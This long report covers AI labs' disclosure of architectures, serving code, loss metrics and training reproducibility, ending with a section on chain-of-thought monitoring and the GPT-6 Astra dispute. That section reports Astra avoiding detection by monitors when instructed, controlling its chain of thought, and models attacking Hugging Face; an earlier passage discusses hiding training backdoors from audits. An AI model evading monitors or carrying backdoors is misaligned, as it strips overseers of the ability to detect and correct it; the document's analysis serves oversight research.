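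Outsiders soon used these releases, sometimes without needing the weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) had predicted that models of this size would keep some layers that can look up any earlier token, but in fewer than half of their layers. Anyone could check this using the small configuration file released with K3, without downloading the 1.56 terabytes of weights. The file lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and 24 use full attention. The full-attention layers make up 26% of the total, almost exactly the same share as in Moonshot's much smaller Kimi Linear model.

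Two other projects built on published methods using the papers alone. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* tested Kimi Delta Attention as a replacement for the linear attention in Qwen3-Next, using models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. For each new token, Kimi Delta Attention looks up what its running summary already holds under that token's key and stores only the difference. It also lets different parts of the summary fade at different rates. The loss fell by about 0.02 and mathematics scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, so the team adopted it. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) used the published pseudocode for Moonshot's Attention Residuals to build a variant that stores the change each layer makes instead of the accumulated total.

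Researchers need the weights to change how a trained model works. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two NVIDIA B200 chips and tested a method in which the model specifies which parts of a text its sparse attention should search. One variant searched 3.3 times as many positions in total as the unmodified model. Negative results like this are useful to other designers, and researchers could not have obtained this one through an API.

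### Separate optimisation components

A lab can also publish some of the code that makes its models cheap to run and keep the rest. In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek released several components, including FlashMLA for attention, DeepEP for moving data between chips in mixture-of-experts models, DeepGEMM for low-precision arithmetic, and a program that spreads work evenly among experts. It then described its complete serving system and reported its speed, but didn't release the system's software.

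DeepSeek gave its reasons that April in *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*. Its engine had begun as a copy of vLLM more than a year earlier, and DeepSeek had changed it so heavily for its own models that others would find it hard to adapt. The engine also depended on internal tools for managing DeepSeek's computers, and the company's small research team couldn't maintain a large public project. DeepSeek said it would instead extract reusable features and contribute its improvements to existing open projects.

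A lab that sells API access also has a commercial reason to keep its engine private, which DeepSeek didn't mention. But DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, because the components and figures it published helped competing hosts a great deal. SGLang's developers combined several of the components in their own system and in May 2025 reported 22,300 output tokens per second from each server of eight H100 chips. DeepSeek had reported an average of about 14,800 per server for its live service, which used the less powerful H800. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one comes from a controlled test and the other from real traffic, but they show that outsiders could build a fast system without DeepSeek's engine.

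DeepSeek has continued this policy with V4. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips spend much of their time sending tokens to one another. DeepSeek wrote a program called MegaMoE that sends one group of tokens while the chip processes another, which made typical workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast. The method worked on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek released only the version written for NVIDIA's CUDA software, so hosts with Huawei chips have to write their own code.

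The V4 report also tells chip makers how much communication speed the larger model, Pro, needs. Sending one token to one expert takes 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the width of the hidden state, and the expert then performs 6*hd* operations, where *d* is the expert's own width of 3,072. The ratio is

$$\frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144 \text{ operations per byte}$$

If a chip can perform no more than 6,144 operations in the time it takes to transfer one byte, the calculation takes at least as long as the transfer, so the transfer can happen entirely during the calculation. Faster connections would then bring little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chip makers not to devote extra silicon to them.

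Moonshot AI released three components with K3. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes FlashKDA as fast code for Kimi Delta Attention, MoonEP as a system for sharing work evenly between chips, and AgentENV as software for the isolated virtual computers where the model practises tasks. Moonshot also wrote a caching method for vLLM, because a running summary is harder to reuse than an ordinary KV cache.

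The caching method shows how much a single withheld optimisation could matter. Moonshot cuts its $3.00 price per million input tokens to $0.30 for tokens already in its cache, and it reports that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work come from the cache. At exactly 90%, a customer pays on average

$$0.9 \times \$0.30 + 0.1 \times \$3.00 = \$0.57$$

per million. A host that charged Moonshot's full input price and had no working cache would be more than five times as expensive. A lab could therefore release its weights, withhold one piece of serving code, and keep most coding customers for itself until someone else wrote a replacement.

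### A measured result without the method

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well its base models (models that have not yet gone through post-training) predict text. Labs usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where it stands, but said that shared safety measures were more urgent.

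The measure is the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models did not see in training. For *N* tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It has since dropped below 0.8, and OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76.

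OpenAI did not explain how it achieved this. It attributed the rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. It did not say how much came from architecture, data or larger training runs. Nobody can calculate a compute multiplier from the figures, because they give the loss but not the computation used.

Readers can still draw some conclusions from the figures about where progress came from. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noticed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A competitor could conclude the same and change its research priorities.

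That conclusion is uncertain because OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokeniser splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.91 per token becomes 0.91/0.9, or about 1.01. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the figures could understate the progress between the two models. thezvi reports this concern and a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

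Outsiders can't settle the matter because the test data is OpenAI's private code. Microsoft is an apparent exception. It scored its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819 on the same data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different labs' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI could make the measure easier to check, without revealing more about its models' architecture, by reporting loss per character on a public text written after the models were trained.

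### When findings on a simplified version carry over

Researchers who study an open relative usually want to learn something about the larger or closed model that people actually use. Whether they can depends on four questions:

1. **Mechanism:** Does the production model use the same operations for the behaviour under study?
2. **Scale:** Is it of similar size, or does the finding hold across several sizes with a clear trend?
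3. **Post-training:** Did the lab train both models towards similar goals, by similar methods and for a similar length of time?
4. **Serving arithmetic:** Do both run with the same number formats, compression and other shortcuts, and under a similar load?

Some findings can be interpreted without good answers to all four questions. Memory use per token depends on the mechanism and the number format, but hardly at all on post-training. How openly a model reasons depends heavily on post-training. Speed depends most on how the model is served.

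The table applies the questions to two pairs of models. In the first, outsiders want to use DiffusionGemma to learn about the closed Gemini Diffusion. In the second, they want to use DeepSeek-V4-Flash to learn about V4-Pro.

| Question | DiffusionGemma and Gemini Diffusion | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Both use text diffusion, but outsiders can't see what Gemini Diffusion passes between steps | The same two kinds of compressed attention alternate in both; the first two layers differ, and Pro selects 1,024 cache entries where Flash selects 512 |
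| Scale | 3.8 billion active parameters against an undisclosed number | 13 billion active parameters against 49 billion |
| Post-training | Known only for DiffusionGemma | The same process: train specialists, then distil them into one model |
| Serving arithmetic | Known only for DiffusionGemma | Both store most expert weights as 4-bit numbers |

The finding that DiffusionGemma is about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 is therefore weak evidence about Gemini Diffusion. Engels and colleagues warn that it may not hold for future models either. They note that DiffusionGemma's design pushes the lists it passes between steps towards the numerical codes of real words, which is probably why people can interpret them. A model without this feature could be much harder to read, as could a model with the same design after a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a lab rewards correct answers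 regardless of how the model reached them.

DiffusionGemma's speed may not carry over to a busy service either. Google measured the 1,456 tokens per second with a single request running. At about 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 with speculative decoding began to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma, because ordinary models use a chip more efficiently when it can process many requests together. Google says it had not yet tuned DiffusionGemma for larger loads, so that number may change.

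Results on V4-Flash are a much better guide to V4-Pro. The experiment on controlling attention, for example, concerns a mechanism that both models share, though its exact figures might change because Pro selects twice as many cache entries and has more layers. Findings about ability carry over less well. DeepSeek reports that Flash trails Pro on the most complex agent tasks and needs a larger reasoning budget to match it on others. If Flash lacks the skill to complete a safety test, Pro may still be able to complete it. The weights of both models are open, so a researcher with enough hardware can repeat the experiment on Pro.

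When the production model is closed, only the lab can supply the missing information. It could do so without describing the whole architecture, for example by stating that the open and closed models pass information between steps in the same way and differ in size by a certain factor. Or it could repeat the published experiment on the closed model and report whether the result held. Google could do this with the tests in the DiffusionGemma study. Doing so would reveal very little and would make the open release much better evidence about Google's other diffusion models.

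### How much disclosure survives the next release

Information a lab publishes about one model may not apply to the next. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured how often labs keep up their disclosures. They examined 41 releases from 17 model families, 27 with open weights and 14 that also provide substantial training code and data information. They scored each release on 24 yes-or-no requirements from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Fifteen concern the training data and four concern computation. The rest cover training methods, any other models the release was built on, and whether test questions appeared in the training data.

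Releases with only open weights met an average of 5.2 of the 24 requirements, while those in the more open group averaged 16.1. Part of this gap comes from how Islam and Zaman defined the groups, because training code and data count towards both the definition and the score. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the training data, but only five met the requirement on how the developer had acquired it, and none broke it down by subject.

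Islam and Zaman then compared each release with the one before it, which gave 24 comparisons in ten families. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The earlier releases in these comparisons met 173 requirements in total, counting each release's score once. Their successors failed to meet 38 of those, so

$$\frac{173 - 38}{173} \approx 78\%$$

of the disclosures survived to the next release. The later releases also met 28 requirements that their predecessors had not.

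| Family | Scores out of 24, oldest release first |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |

What a lab discloses can change even when its score does not. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 added three disclosures and dropped three others, including the compute used for the final training run. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share of each, but later reports replaced these details with broader categories.

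DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 even though its V4 report specifies the network in great detail. None of the audit's 24 requirements concerns network design, so a lab could publish a complete account of a new architecture and still score close to zero. The audit is good evidence of what labs disclose about data and computation, but it doesn't show whether they are becoming more secretive about architecture.

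The study has other limits. GPT-5.6 first proposed each score. Both researchers checked every score, but the second worked from the first's records, so there is no independent measure of how consistent the scoring was. The study mostly excluded releases without a technical report, which probably makes disclosure look better than it is. A lost point also doesn't prove that a lab withheld something on purpose, because a lab's score fell even if it had just reused its earlier data process without saying so.

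The full 2025 index scores companies instead of individual releases, out of 100, on a much wider range of subjects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall overstates how much existing companies changed, because the 2025 edition introduced new requirements and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Islam and Zaman applied the same requirements to every release and found a milder decline, from an average of 7.2 to 6.8 across their 24 comparisons.

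Labs could prevent some of these losses with very little work. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed. DeepSeek's V4 report already does this for architecture by saying that any detail it doesn't mention follows V3. A similar sentence about data and computation would let readers tell whether a practice that isn't mentioned is unchanged or has been left out.

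## What others need to reproduce an architecture result

To check a test score that a lab reports for a new architecture, outsiders need the model's weights. But they can't tell from the weights alone whether the score came from the architecture or from better data or longer training.

### Three kinds of reproduction

People use "reproduce" to mean at least three things. One is re-running a released model on the same tests to see whether it gets the reported scores. Another is retraining it from the published recipe to see whether the new model is about as good. A third is testing the design by building it in other code and at other sizes, and comparing it with a well-tuned version of the standard design.

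| Job | What outsiders need | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the model | Weights, code to run them, the test questions and the scoring rules | The released model gets the reported scores |
| Retraining the model | Architecture, sizes and settings, training code, the same or very similar data, and the hardware | The recipe produces a model of that quality |
| Testing the design | A complete description of the architecture and enough computing for many training runs | The design itself brings an improvement, and not only in the lab's own setup |

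Re-running a benchmark is easy if the lab explains how it scored the answers. For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) needed scores for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2, to compare with their own. They ran Ai2's public weights and got 26.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the same score Ai2 had reported. Their scores matched Ai2's wherever both teams used the same question format. Without knowing Ai2's format, they could have mistaken a difference in format for an error.

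To retrain a model, others need much more from the lab, above all the training data. DeepSeek and Moonshot withhold their data, so nobody outside those labs can retrain V4 or Kimi K3. Anyone retraining a model also has to decide how closely the results must match the original, because two runs of the same recipe give slightly different results.

Testing a design requires less from the lab than retraining the original model does. Outsiders can train both the new design and the standard one on any suitable text, so they don't need the original weights or data. A sufficiently clear paper may be all they need, but they then have to do a lot of work themselves.

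### Why a design's advantage is hardest to confirm

A single training run can show that a recipe works, but a fair comparison takes many. Suppose a team compares two designs at four model sizes, tries five learning rates for each, and repeats every run three times to measure random variation. It needs

$$2 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 = 120 \text{ runs}$$

If each model is half the size of the next and trains on half as much text, each run takes a quarter of the compute of a run at the next size up. The 120 runs then take about as much compute as 40 runs at the largest size. If a team tunes only the new design to save money, that design could win simply because the team tuned it more carefully.

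Many published advantages seem to have depended on the setting in which researchers first measured them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tried many published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. The changes that did help were mostly either minor or developed in that same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspected that gains may depend heavily on implementation details. Their result doesn't prove that the original experiments were wrong, since a change may need different settings to work in a new codebase.

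An advantage can also disappear as models grow. In the *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues describe how the Chinese lab MiniMax combined linear and full attention in its M1 model, then returned to full attention in every layer of M2. During M2's development, the hybrid versions had matched full attention on standard tests, but at larger scale they did clearly worse on multi-step reasoning. The software for serving them was also less mature. The report comes from Subquadratic, which sells a competing kind of attention and so has an interest in this account. Alibaba and Moonshot still use hybrids in their largest open models, which suggests that the outcome depends on the particular hybrid and how a lab trains it. But a team that ran only standard tests on small models would have missed MiniMax's problem.

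### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which describes a network that Sapient, a lab in Singapore, presented as inspired by the brain. One part, H, handles slow planning, and another, L, handles fast, detailed computation. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid.

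Sapient released its code, and the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark tested it. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on 100 puzzles that are not available online, nine points lower than on the public puzzles. ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty, and it considered the drop large but still normal. If the model had only fitted itself to the public puzzles, its score could have fallen to 10% or lower. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%. The run on the 100 puzzles took about nine hours and cost $148.50, which includes training because the program trains and answers in a single run.

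ARC Prize confirmed that the model worked about as well as Sapient had reported. It then used the open code to find out why, by changing one part of the program at a time.

| What ARC Prize changed | Result on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replaced the H and L network with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 percentage points of the original |
| Let the model refine its answer once in training, instead of never | 13 points higher |
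| Let it make up to eight passes in training, instead of one | About twice the score |
| Trained it only on examples from the 400 puzzles in the test, without 560 others | 31%, compared with 41% |
| Made 300 altered copies of each puzzle, instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The two-part network that gave the model its name contributed little. ARC Prize replaced it with a transformer that hadn't been tuned, and the original performed only slightly better. Part of that lead may have come from the original network using more computation. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back into the model so that it can try to improve the answer. Sapient's paper described this loop much less thoroughly than the two-part network.

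The loop helped mainly by changing what the model learned. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes and tested it with only one. It still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. More passes during the test added much less.

The experiments also showed that the model can solve only puzzles whose identification numbers, assigned by the program, it saw in training. It trains on the worked examples from those puzzles but never sees the test answers. Someone who read only the headline result might have assumed that the model had learned a general skill from 1,000 puzzles and applied it to unfamiliar ones.

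A later result fits this explanation. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, repeatedly refines its answer using a single network of about 7 million parameters, without separate planning and working networks. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The hierarchy may still matter on other tasks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* also reports nearly perfect results on difficult Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, and ARC Prize didn't repeat its experiments on those. Anyone can do so, because both Sapient's code and ARC Prize's modified version are public.

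### Rebuilding Titans without the code

Di Nepi and colleagues had to fill in missing details when they rebuilt Titans without Google's code. Titans splits a long input into chunks and uses its memory to carry information between them. The Titans paper didn't make clear whether the model should base its predictions on all the chunks or only the last one. It was also unclear whether the model should shorten its output to the original chunk size after adding material from memory, and whether the main block was meant to be a single unit or one layer in a stack. These three choices alone allow eight different models. The paper also omitted the number of layers and attention heads and the method for encoding positions.

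Di Nepi and colleagues tried several plausible answers to each question. When they used the model to recommend films, adding the memory raised its mean reciprocal rank from 0.34 to 0.44, compared with 0.45 for BERT4Rec, an established model. Mean reciprocal rank is higher when the right film appears nearer the top of the list.

Di Nepi and colleagues ran a forecasting test that the original paper had also used. The memory on its own had an average squared error of 0.487, slightly better than the two established models they ran (0.493 and 0.552) but worse than Google's reported results. The rebuilt model may have had the wrong settings, or it may have needed more tuning, which is the explanation they favour. Google's result may also depend on something the paper doesn't mention. With the original code, they could have run both versions and looked for the difference.

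They also tested the idea that the memory keeps learning while the model is in use, by freezing the rest of the network and letting only the memory update. Accuracy barely changed. They suggest the frozen parts may no longer have matched the updated memory.

Di Nepi and colleagues tested inputs of at most 512 tokens, which are too short to check the most striking results in *Titans*. *Titans* reports tests in which a model must find a fact hidden in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, the version they mainly rebuilt scored 95.2% on one such test, while TTT, an earlier design that also learns as it reads, scored zero. A memory should matter most in long texts like these, so the rebuilt model's mixed results on short inputs are weak evidence against the original claim.

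### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Even when a lab publishes everything, outsiders normally can't reproduce the exact weights. These depend on the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software versions and hardware, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026). A release could meet every requirement in the top class of the Model Openness Framework and still not let anyone rebuild the weights exactly.

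Much of the problem comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If ⊕ means "add, then round", it gets

$$(1.00 \oplus 0.004) \oplus 0.004 = 1.00 \oplus 0.004 = 1.00$$

$$1.00 \oplus (0.004 \oplus 0.004) = 1.00 \oplus 0.008 = 1.01$$

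In the first calculation, the machine rounds away each small number separately. In the second, it adds the small numbers together first, and their sum is large enough to change the last digit. Real chips usually keep more digits, but they split a sum into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware. A tiny difference after one training step slightly changes the next step, and the difference between the two runs gradually grows.

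Some other differences between chips can also make the same training run give different results. One chip may multiply two numbers, round, add a third and round again, while another rounds only once at the end. Chips from different makers also produce different random numbers from the same starting value. Standard training software has a "deterministic" mode, which makes a run repeatable on the same machine but not on different hardware.

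An outsider who retrains the model from the published data will get slightly different weights. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because the two models will usually be about equally good. It matters to someone who wants to know whether the lab really used the data it published. According to Donaghy and colleagues, a few examples are enough to train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The weights would differ slightly and the scores would be similar whether or not the lab had added such examples, so comparing the two models could easily miss them.

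### Checking OPEN-1B one training step at a time

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, with a way to check its training exactly. Gensyn's software, RepOps, performs each sum in the same order and with the same rounding rules on every supported chip. It calculates each random number from the starting value and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers don't depend on the hardware. The order of the training text doesn't depend on how many chips are used.

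The training run had 80,957 steps, each of which adjusted the weights once. After every step, Gensyn recorded a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the model's state changes. An auditor can load the state from before a step, process the published text for that step, and compare the resulting hash with Gensyn's. A single consumer graphics card, an ordinary processor or a recent Mac is enough, because the auditor's computer can work in sequence through the calculations that 48 chips shared during training.

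During most of the run, each step covered 4.7 million tokens. Based on Gensyn's figures for a server with eight H100 chips, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a step and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor checking a step between checkpoints would probably have to replay the steps since the previous checkpoint first. Gensyn therefore wants many people to check different steps.

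They would need to check nearly all of them to rule out a backdoor. If the company had secretly changed the data in *k* steps and auditors checked a randomly chosen fraction *f* of all steps, the chance that they would catch at least one altered step is roughly

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If ten steps of a run were altered, auditors who check 1% of the run have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them, while auditors who check half have a 99.9% chance. If only one step was altered, auditors who check half the run have a 50% chance of missing it.

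The main drawback of this precision was slower training. Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 chips over 29.5 days, or about 34,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that comes to $68,000 to $102,000. Donaghy and colleagues say reproducible training takes about five times as long as training with well-optimised ordinary software, but their comparison leaves out the hashes. With a hash after every step, as in the actual run, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second. Ordinary software processed 1,136,000 on the same hardware, 6.7 times as many, and would have finished in about four days.

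To limit the slowdown, Gensyn did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. By the end of training, the model's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a comparison run that used ordinary software and 16-bit numbers. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, but OLMo trained on ten times as much text.

Leading models are far larger than OPEN-1B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about eight times as many active parameters as OPEN-1B has in total, and DeepSeek trained it on at least 80 times as many tokens, so its training took very roughly 650 times as much computation. Few labs would accept even a fivefold increase in cost at that scale. Gensyn expects to remove most of the overhead from hashing, but the arithmetic would still be slower.

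A lab would also have to publish its training data, code and many intermediate versions of its model before the public could audit it this way. Gensyn could do so because it used public datasets and a fairly conventional transformer. It also calls RepOps proprietary, so auditors have to rely on Gensyn's own library to check its work. Even a perfect audit would only prove how Gensyn trained the model. To learn whether a new architecture is better than the standard one, researchers would still have to train both.

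### Subquadratic's undisclosed attention method

A claim by Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, shows how much outsiders can check when a company keeps its design secret. In June 2026 the company announced that its new attention method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention, needed 64.5 times less computation than full attention at a million tokens. Ramirez and colleagues explain that the company took an existing open-weight model, replaced its attention and trained it further on long texts. They describe what the method was meant to achieve but put its mechanism "outside the scope of this report".

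Subquadratic hired no one to rebuild the method, as far as its report shows, but the data firm Appen tested the model. According to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*, Appen used the API without access to the weights or training data. For the speed test, Appen received the source code of the attention operation and ran it beside FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for full attention. At a million tokens, Subquadratic's code was 56 times as fast. This is good evidence that the code is fast, but the test covered a single attention operation, not a whole model.

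Reports differ on the longest input Appen used to test the model's accuracy. Clubic says Appen measured 98% at 12 million tokens but later says Appen tested only up to two million. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* says Appen reported near-perfect results at both six and 12 million. Ramirez and colleagues based their own 98% on 50 questions, so the model missed one. With so few questions, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 89% to almost 100%.

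Nobody outside the company can tell from these tests how much the new attention contributed to the model's accuracy, because the original model was already capable and also received additional training, which Clubic puts at about a trillion tokens. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't run controlled experiments that apply the same training to different architectures. They could give the original model the same extra training with its own attention and publish both sets of results without revealing their method. The comparison would be expensive at a length of a million tokens, but one at shorter lengths would still help.

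Outsiders can now test more than they could in June, because in December Subquadratic released a newer model, Savant, which anyone can use through an API. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the time to the first token as 10.28 seconds for a prompt of one million tokens and 45.00 seconds for four million. Four times as much text took 4.4 times as long. If full attention had taken up most of the time, the wait would have grown by a factor of almost 16.

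Input costs $0.10 per million tokens, according to Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence*, so anyone can repeat this pair of measurements for about 50 cents. But the company could be using more chips for longer prompts, as OpenAI and Anthropic could have been when Epoch AI timed their models. Even reliable evidence that processing time increases linearly with prompt length wouldn't show how the method chooses which tokens to read. Without knowing that, nobody can build the method into another model and test whether it helps.

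### What conferences accept in place of code

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, doesn't require code for every new architecture. According to its author checklist, *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*, "describing the architecture fully might suffice" for a novel architecture. Authors may need to provide more if the contribution is a particular model and its test results.

This is a sensible rule for testing a design, because a team that writes its own code won't repeat the authors' programming errors. But it relies on authors and reviewers to notice what is missing, and authors who know their code well can easily overlook a gap. A lab that can't release its code could ask a colleague who hasn't worked on the project to build a small version from the paper alone. For Titans, this would probably have raised the questions that Di Nepi and colleagues had within days.

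Code also helps when a paper's description is complete but emphasizes the wrong part. ARC Prize could trace the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score to the outer loop because it had the original code. If it had written its own version from the paper and got a lower score, it would have had trouble telling whether the design was flawed or its own code had a mistake.

Conferences can encourage people to check published results. NeurIPS invited reproducibility papers for 2026 through the journal TMLR and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, and the journal's area chairs could also nominate suitable papers.

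## Architectures that affect oversight: what to disclose

Most details of an architecture matter only to people who want to run, copy or test the model, but a few also affect how much of the model's reasoning its overseers can read. In September 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made it harder to oversee, with very few published facts to draw on.

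### Why an ordinary transformer writes down long reasoning

Labs look for signs of misbehaviour in models' chains of thought, often using another model to read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this monitoring as a promising safeguard that still misses some misbehaviour. The paper warns that it may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

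The safeguard depends partly on how transformers work. A layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from the layers above. Only the token the model has just written passes from the last layer back to the first, and people can read that token.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each can perform one step of a calculation where each step depends on the last. The model can complete 60 steps before it writes a token. A 600-step calculation needs at least ten passes through the layers, so the model has to pass intermediate results through at least nine written tokens. Real layers do much more than one step each, but the same kind of limit applies.

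Complexity theory gives this argument some support. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points to problems, including a form of planning, that a computer can solve in a reasonable time but that, under widely believed conjectures, need many consecutive steps however much work it does in parallel. A model with few layers should therefore have trouble planning at length without writing anything down.

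The argument applies only to work that needs many consecutive steps. It does not cover answers that a model recalls from training or computes in parallel. It also does not guarantee that the text is honest or that people can follow it.

A new architecture can let more reasoning bypass the text in at least three ways:

- Looped layers let the hidden state go through more computation before the model writes a token.
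- Hidden-state reasoning, as in Meta's experimental COCONUT method, feeds the final hidden state straight back into the first layer, so the model can reason for many steps without writing any of them down.
- Hidden-state memory stores lists of numbers that the model can read again later, perhaps in a different conversation.

Loops usually affect oversight the least of the three. A looped transformer still writes a token after its last pass, so two or three passes raise the limit on unwritten reasoning but don't remove it. Hidden-state reasoning can remove the limit for as long as it continues.

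### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of Astra. Kahn (2026) described the reaction in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on models' chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

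Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning would stay readable. Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later. He also said that monitoring chains of thought could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

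Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to report on this subject. Pachocki's involvement makes it harder to argue that OpenAI didn't know why outsiders would want the information.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read how their models reasoned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, made the same point to Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". A promise by OpenAI to use few loops wouldn't address this concern, because it wouldn't bind other companies.

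Labs have commercial reasons to go further. Kahn writes that looped transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computation, which would be a compute multiplier of 2 to 10. Most measured multipliers for single architecture changes are below 2, so a lab shouldn't count on the upper end of that range. Kahn adds that reasoning that isn't written out as text is harder for rivals to distil. That benefit is limited because OpenAI already hides the raw chain of thought from its customers, although determined outsiders have sometimes extracted it.

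According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Pachocki also said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders could tell from this that Astra didn't loop dozens of times through a network as deep as GPT-4, but they couldn't tell whether it looped at all.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls this a "substantial decrease". Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

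OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports more favourable results. The company found no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary text, and judged that the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra also behaved better than Sol in most tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags depend partly on what a model writes in its chain of thought, lower monitorability could explain some of the difference. On 9 September, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

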